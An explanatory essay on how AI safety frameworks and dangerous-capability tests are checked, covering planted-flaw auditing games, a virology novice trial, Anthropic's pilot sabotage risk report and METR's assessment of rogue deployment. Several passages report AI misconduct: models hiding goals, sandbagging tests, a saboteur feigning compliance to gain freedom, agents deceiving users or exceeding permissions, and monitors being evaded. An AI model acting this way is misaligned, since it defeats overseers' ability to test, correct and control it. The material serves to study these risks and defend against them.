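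Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developers asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

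Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, makes a stronger criticism of reports from the same three companies, arguing that the results mostly do not support the companies' claims that their models are safe. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, and the model matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without explaining why. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 needed no stronger safeguards against biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what its test thresholds meant or which tests had led to that judgment.

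Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing these examples selectively, so they can't establish how common the problem is. They also don't prove that any of the models was dangerous, because a model can beat experts on written questions and still give a novice little practical help. But a company that claims a model is safe needs to explain why a high score is not a warning, which these companies mostly had not done.

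### The case for flexible wording

Companies have reasons to avoid the firm language that graders reward. The science of testing is young, and a threshold that looks sensible today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Rigid promises might also distort a company's judgement of risk if staff know that an honest finding would force a halt they consider pointless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a promise to act "as appropriate" legally safer than a promise to stop.

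Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they argue that it defeats a framework's other purpose, which is to let outsiders hold the company to account. If a company says it "may" pause, nobody can predict what it will do or show afterwards that it broke its word. They think legal exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. They also worry about clauses that depend on what competitors do, because if one company lowers its standards, the others may use that as a reason to lower theirs.

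The graders have the better argument about accountability, but their scoring could penalise a company for being honest about what it doesn't know. They partly allow for this by giving credit on some criteria for outside audits, which can check what a company does even if it has promised little. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company could also reduce the conflict by publishing in advance which test results would signal a much higher risk than it expects, without binding itself to act on them automatically. Readers would then know if the company changed its mind.

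### Whether graders agree

A score is more trustworthy if a second person, grading independently, would give the same one. At SaferAI, one researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. That process can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent graders, because reviewers who have seen a score may give a similar one.

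Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most tests separately. All three authors then met to settle differences, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Even so, they expect reasonable people using the same rubric to disagree with some of their judgements. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much its seven experts disagreed.

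Comparing different groups' scores gives a rough check on them. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI scored them almost equally. Stelling and colleagues, who graded only the framework, attribute the difference to other groups also counting research and model reports. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked five companies' frameworks in the same order as SaferAI, except that it put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The two groups also sometimes graded different texts. For example, SaferAI's score of 34 percent for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

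### Whether scores predict conduct

Even perfect agreement would show only that graders read the text in the same way. Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything. It could also fail to do what its framework says. xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The institute's reviewers also found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match the companies' policies.

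The obvious way to test a scoring method is to check whether companies with higher scores later behave better or have fewer serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues leave the link between written commitments and practice to future research. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, allows a small comparison. It describes attacks on the safeguards of four companies' models under identical conditions. The testers wanted to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

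| Company | SaferAI score, whole framework | SaferAI score, misuse safeguards | Institute's grade for framework | FAR.AI's test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% | B− | Held |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% | C+ | Held |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 40% | C | Broke for under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | 19% | D | Broke for under $300 |

SaferAI graded the four companies' frameworks months before FAR.AI tested their models. The two companies with the highest-scoring frameworks were also the two whose safeguards held, but with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six. SaferAI's narrower score, for the written description of safeguards against misuse, matched the test results less well. Google DeepMind scored 40 percent, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its model's safeguards were easy to break.

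A stronger correlation across more companies would still leave the cause uncertain, as with aviation's safety record, because careful companies may both write better frameworks and make their models harder to misuse. If so, the score could help an outsider guess which companies take more care, but rewriting a framework to raise its score would not make the company's models harder to misuse.

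## Testing the tests with planted hazards and real-world trials

A company can follow a strict framework exactly and still miss hazards that its tests don't detect. A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and prompts, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

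Researchers can check the tests in two ways. They can plant a hazard and see whether testers find it. They can also have people attempt the real task with and without the model's help, to learn whether high test scores correspond to danger outside the test.

### Estimating what testers missed

Software engineers use a method called fault seeding to estimate how many faults remain in a program after testing. Suppose an engineer adds 20 faults to a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 15 of them, or 75 percent. The testers also find 9 faults that were already there. If they caught the same share of these original faults, the program contained 9 ÷ 0.75, or 12 original faults, 3 of which they haven't found.

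The method assumes that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. If the natural faults were half as likely to be found, the testers caught 37.5 percent of them, which means the program contained 24 natural faults and 15 remain. Engineers are likely to plant the kinds of fault they can think of, and testers are likely to look for the same kinds, so the estimate of remaining faults will often be too low.

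Luck also affects the estimate. Finding 15 of only 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate from about 51 to 91 percent, which would leave between one and nine natural faults undetected.

An AI model may have only one serious hazard or none, so an estimate of how many remain is less useful than it is for software. The detection rate is still useful because it shows how reassuring a clean test result should be. Researchers also need to test some harmless models to measure false alarms.

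### Fake bombs at airports

Airport security has used planted hazards for years. In 2015, auditors working for the Inspector General of the US Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to get mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. John Roth, the Inspector General, told Congress the results were "disappointing and troubling". Roth (2015) reports in *TSA* that the auditors tested eight airports of different sizes and got consistent results at all of them, with failures in technology, procedures and people.

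The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies* (2015), confirms that the department keeps the numbers secret. The famous figure comes from unnamed officials who spoke to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of about 4 percent. If the figure is right, bad luck can't explain it, because screeners with a true detection rate above about 12 percent would be very unlikely to catch only 3 of 70. In one test, a metal detector went off, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

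One objection is that such testers are better than any real attacker. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that undercover testers knew the agency's procedures exactly and could hide items in ways that even the best terrorists could not. If planted hazards are harder to find than real ones, the tests make screening look worse than it is. The objection is weaker for the 2015 tests, because Roth testified that the auditors had no special knowledge or training.

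The Inspector General's office repeated the exercise two years later and again reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures (DHS OIG, 2017). A source told ABC News that screening had failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). Outsiders can't tell whether security improved between the two rounds, because they don't know whether the tests were equally hard.

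The TSA also ran covert tests of its own screeners. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the TSA decided in 2015 that one of its testing programmes had probably overstated how well screeners did. The TSA redesigned its tests, but the problem persisted. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors analysed more than 15,000 tests in which headquarters teams and airport staff had tried the same kinds of scenario. At checkpoints, headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates than airport staff did in all three six-month periods examined.

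When GAO auditors watched the airport-run tests, they found likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

The choice of what to plant can also mislead. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through its faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios in the next year's tests of screeners involved those lanes. Even if screeners had caught every planted item, the TSA would still have known little about attacks through those lanes.

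### Models with hidden flaws

AI researchers plant a hazard by training a flaw into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed these "auditing games" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). For the paper, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to uncover the goal.

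These experiments are hard to run with people, because few have the skills and nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes using AI agents instead, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The agents may do worse on unfamiliar models, because the researchers used the same game to develop them.

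Anthropic used a different agent in its safety assessment of the Claude 4 models. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, including deliberately doing poor research. Ten behaviours are too few to show that dangerous flaws are harder to find. But if a company reports only an overall detection rate, readers can't tell whether the missed behaviours were the more dangerous ones.

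*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent.

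Success varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained in one way and helped much less on others. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3 percent. A company that tested each tool separately would have missed another problem that Sheshadri and colleagues found. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent, because it used them too little or misread the results.

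Every model in AuditBench had a flaw, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model appear to be below a capability threshold. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prepared five models. Two scored below their ability on certain tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

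The auditors had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

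In the second phase, training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance on it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model, whether or not they can detect it. An accurate score may be enough for a company trying to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

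### A test of a company's own audit

Most of these exercises tested auditing methods in general. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a company's actual process. Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. They ran a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model.

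An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results and, within two hours, correctly sorted all five models into saboteurs and harmless models. The researcher estimated the chance that each model was trying to harm the company at above 97 percent for every saboteur and below 50 percent for both harmless models.

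The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into a report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This weakness is specific and fixable, and Anthropic might have missed it if it had only checked whether staff had completed the audit.

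| Exercise | Auditor | Planted flaws found | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ten planted behaviours | AI agent, with a person reading transcripts | 7 of 10 | Not reported |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | AI agent | 35.5% with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool | No harmless models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Team of 3–4 people | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
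| Treutlein and colleagues | One person and an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The results in the last two rows differ partly because Taylor's team tried to defeat the auditors, while Treutlein and colleagues chose saboteurs that made little effort to hide. Their experiment is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch an obvious saboteur, but it doesn't show how the audit would do against a careful one. The audit was also tested on only three saboteurs. Catching all three is compatible with missing as many as 63 percent of such models, by the same calculation that applies to three releases without an accident.

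Nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag unintentionally, because the team trained the behaviour in directly. A model that came to sandbag through its own reasoning might be easier to catch if it wrote that reasoning down, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. The detection rates for planted flaws could therefore be too low or too high for natural ones. They are more reliable for comparing two audit methods on the same set of models, or for finding the step at which an audit loses evidence.

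### Biology tests and the activation of May 2025

Planted flaws can show whether testers notice what they are looking for, but not whether a high test score corresponds to real danger, which has been the main dispute about tests for biological weapons risk.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3. The company's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional. It did not claim that the model had crossed this threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out because the model's knowledge and abilities had improved.

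The following month, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests behind such decisions in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Four of the eight companies they looked at had published nothing about testing their models for biological risk. Among the other four, many of the tests were sets of questions with fixed answers, including about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

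Models already had near-perfect scores on most public question sets. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of what makes the real task difficult. One set asks models to spot errors that its makers had inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best models did better. Even so, Ho and Berg were wary of concluding from written answers that a model would help an amateur.

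Other tests were hard for outsiders to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, which would be 125 percent. This may make sense if scores could exceed 100, but Anthropic had published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable when details could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that it explained omissions as harmless as the score range.

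The tests also did little to address the objection of the strongest sceptics, who argue that a chatbot cannot supply the manual skill and well-equipped laboratory needed to make a weapon. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make weapons, but made it plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision. They suggested that researchers would have to put novices in a real laboratory to learn more.

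### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

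Participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus that researchers routinely use to carry genes into cells. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

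The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

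The interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this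 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

The trial also suggests why high test scores did not lead to laboratory success. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better. People who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task than those who used them less.

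### Was the activation a false alarm?

The trial is unusually relevant to whether Anthropic raised a false alarm, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 itself without the company's added filters. If most of them had built the virus with the model's help, few people would doubt that the alarm was justified.

The result is weak evidence for a false alarm. Participants moved freely between three companies' models, so there is no separate figure for Opus 4. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which left out stages where a model might have helped with planning or an attacker might have failed regardless. They also gave participants only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might take longer, practise more and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

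Even a more precise result might not have settled the matter, because Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly". If models multiplied success by 2.62, the top of the interval, about 17 percent of novices would complete the core tasks, up from 6.6 percent. Some people would call that a significant increase, and others would point out that five in six still failed. A company that wants a trial to test its threshold has to decide beforehand how large an increase would count.

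This trial therefore cannot show whether the activation was a false alarm. The decision was still sensible. Anthropic had claimed only that it could not rule the danger out, and about nine months later, the largest trial of its kind could not clearly rule it out either. A needless precaution would also have done little harm compared with a pandemic. But if a company adds safeguards whenever it can't exclude a danger, its decisions reveal little about whether its tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

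The trial is even less informative about the models of late 2026. It ended in August 2025, and two new models came out during its final weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available, and companies have since released much stronger ones. A company could not reasonably cite the trial to show that a current model is below a biological threshold. It could not rely on the older question sets either, because Ho and Berg consider a near-perfect score on them ambiguous. They suggested repeating laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months. That would help, but because the trials are so slow, companies would still have to base each release decision on evidence about an earlier model.

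### When a model recognises a test

Airport screeners who recognised the test bag could pay more attention than usual. A model that recognises a test might similarly behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide an ability. According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers have found that leading models can show awareness of being tested, behave differently during tests, and imitate the performance of weaker models.

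In an audit of one of the saboteur models trained by Treutlein and colleagues, a supposed employee pressed the model to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal of harming Anthropic, considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. It would have passed if judged by its action alone, and the auditor could catch it only because it had written down its reasoning.

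Fault seeding assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones, which may not hold if a model can recognise tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real. An auditor who runs 2,100 test conversations should see about 21 incidents. If the model recognises 99 percent of the conversations as tests and behaves well in them, the auditor should expect about 0.2 incidents and will probably see none. A planted saboteur that doesn't recognise tests would still produce about 21, so the audit would appear to work well. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that notice when they are being audited, and list this among the improvements needed.

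Trials with people are probably harder for a model to recognise, because a novice's questions over several weeks look much like ordinary use. But if a model gave deliberately poor advice because it had noticed the study, researchers would see little difference between the two groups and might conclude that the model was harmless. Comparing the groups would not show that the poor advice was deliberate. Ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the wrong DNA sequences in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but that explanation will be less convincing for models that make fewer mistakes.

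Some remedies from airport security would carry over to AI. The TSA's inspection office, whose test data GAO auditors judged good, warns the local security director only just before a test. It gives its testers detailed cover stories, tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves. It also discards results from screeners who have faced the same item before. AI companies could have outsiders prepare the planted hazards, base test conversations on real use and retire those conversations once a model might have seen them in training.

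These measures make a test harder to recognise, but a more capable model may recognise it anyway. The training used by Taylor and colleagues can restore a hidden ability even if the model recognises the test, but it requires at least one correct answer to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply such answers for abilities beyond those of any human, such as finding kinds of security flaw that no person has discovered.

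## Pilot applications

A pilot application is a trial run of a whole framework or assessment on a real system before anything depends on the result. Planted hazards and laboratory trials usually test one part of a framework. A pilot can show whether staff can gather the evidence the process requires, how much that costs and where assessors disagree. It can also show whether the process could have produced an unfavorable result. If a pilot would have ended in approval whatever the facts were, it tests only whether the company can write the document.

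Organisers can make it harder for a company to steer a pilot by settling the terms before they see any results. They should say which systems, uses and harms the pilot covers, because otherwise the company could drop an awkward one halfway through. They should also write down what finding would count as a failure. If they agree on which models, documents and staff assessors will have access to, the assessors can report any later refusal. Publication rights matter too, because a company that can veto a report can keep outsiders from hearing about pilots that went badly.

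### Anthropic's rehearsal with Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company's policy required a similar document for any future model that crossed a certain threshold for AI research ability. Opus 4 had not crossed it, so nothing depended on the result. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company wanted to practise writing such a document, and having others review it, before it had to rely on one.

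Bowman and colleagues called their document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk, not arguing that it fell below a preset limit. That was candid, but it left the pilot with no standard for passing. They concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and gave no probability, because they did not think people understood the dangers well enough to agree on one.

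*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by the report's lead author, describes the tidier case the team had first planned, with three largely independent arguments: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend to commit any, and staff would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Current models could already do considerable harm if they were not monitored. The team was fairly convinced that Opus 4 had no hidden malign goals, but couldn't rule out rare lapses. And no leading company had all the monitoring that the third argument needed.

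The team therefore combined weaker evidence of all three kinds. It made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The team then listed nine routes to catastrophe and rated the protections against each. The table leaves out some route-specific protections, such as the security around the model's weights.

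| What the model might do | Actions it would need to take | Protection from lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important safety projects | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poison the training data of later models | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
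| Leak company secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copy itself to an outside server and operate there | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Run an unmonitored copy on Anthropic's computers | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage research at another AI developer | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distort decisions in a major government | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

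The three general claims are most reassuring about plans that require many misdeeds or difficult ones, since the model would have to avoid detection each time. They are less reassuring about a single simple act. Anthropic considered leaks the least well-controlled route, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. In a small test, staff ran 11 scenarios ten times each, and Opus 4 leaked nothing. If all 110 runs were independent, the upper bound on the leak rate in such scenarios would be about 3 percent by the rule of three. But the ten runs of each scenario may be nearly identical, and if there were effectively only 11 independent trials, the upper bound would be 24 percent.

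Bowman says the pilot report took about six months and meant talking to hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice if the model misbehaved, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although the case against two or three of the nine routes depended on those permissions. It also listed possible improvements, and estimated that automatic monitoring of most internal use, with the power to interrupt a model, could cut the risks more than tenfold.

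Six months was too long given the pace of releases. Anthropic had specified what would put a later model outside the report's scope, such as a gain in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress. Opus 4.1 was within scope, but by the time the report came out, Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it judged that the report covered neither. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at noticing they were being tested.

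### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, reviewed the report before publication. The Stress-Testing team had the same information as the writers, checked their facts and reanalysed many of the results. According to Bowman, the team objected to some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

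METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sorts objections into three grades, the most serious being "critical" issues, which would probably change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical issues, three significant ones and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones, and Anthropic addressed many of these by revising its report. METR agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk. It also agreed with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims.

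Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what a model can do without writing it down. Opus 4 could write out its reasoning before it answered. Anthropic argued that a model with a secret motive would need to reason about how to hide it, and that monitors would then probably notice. METR replied that hiding a motive might not take much reasoning, because training could teach a model not to mention it. For the same reason, METR thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still considered the risk low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

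METR was also less impressed than Anthropic by exercises in which auditors had found planted flaws. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so METR thought finding them revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch rare or sophisticated ones.

The review exposed a mistake, which is the best evidence that it did more than approve a document. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that this had happened only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the extent might not have been negligible. Staff had misunderstood one another. Anthropic corrected the report and sped up some changes to its training practices. A reviewer who only collected signed answers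 would probably have missed the error.

METR had less success checking other answers. It planned to compare the company's replies with the accounts of employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one such employee. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, an estimate that supported the argument that the new model was only a moderate step forward. Follow-up questions did uncover an honest mistake, but they might not catch a company that deliberately misled its reviewers.

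Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to withhold the passages it removed from its own public report.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern, and they published without waiting for consensus. The dispute about unwritten reasoning will matter more as models improve, because METR's reassurance depended on Opus 4's weaknesses. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

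### METR's assessment of four companies

For its own pilot, METR wrote the argument instead of reviewing a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment is similar to the unmonitored copy in Anthropic's list.

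Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically, rather than each model at release, so it could cover models that only a company's own staff use.

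METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and company information. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
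- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, in the role of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This matters because the best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

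METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Unlike Anthropic's pilot, this one produced a finding that a company might not want to publish. The two conclusions are compatible, since a small rogue deployment need not lead to catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic had already rated its monitoring as weak protection against this route. It had relied partly on Opus 4's limited abilities, and that protection weakens as models improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an early test of that forecast. METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris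 Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

METR was unusually open about the concessions it had made. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave without any public disclosure before it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, though there is no evidence that this happened.

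The companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR also depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One commenter on the report's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

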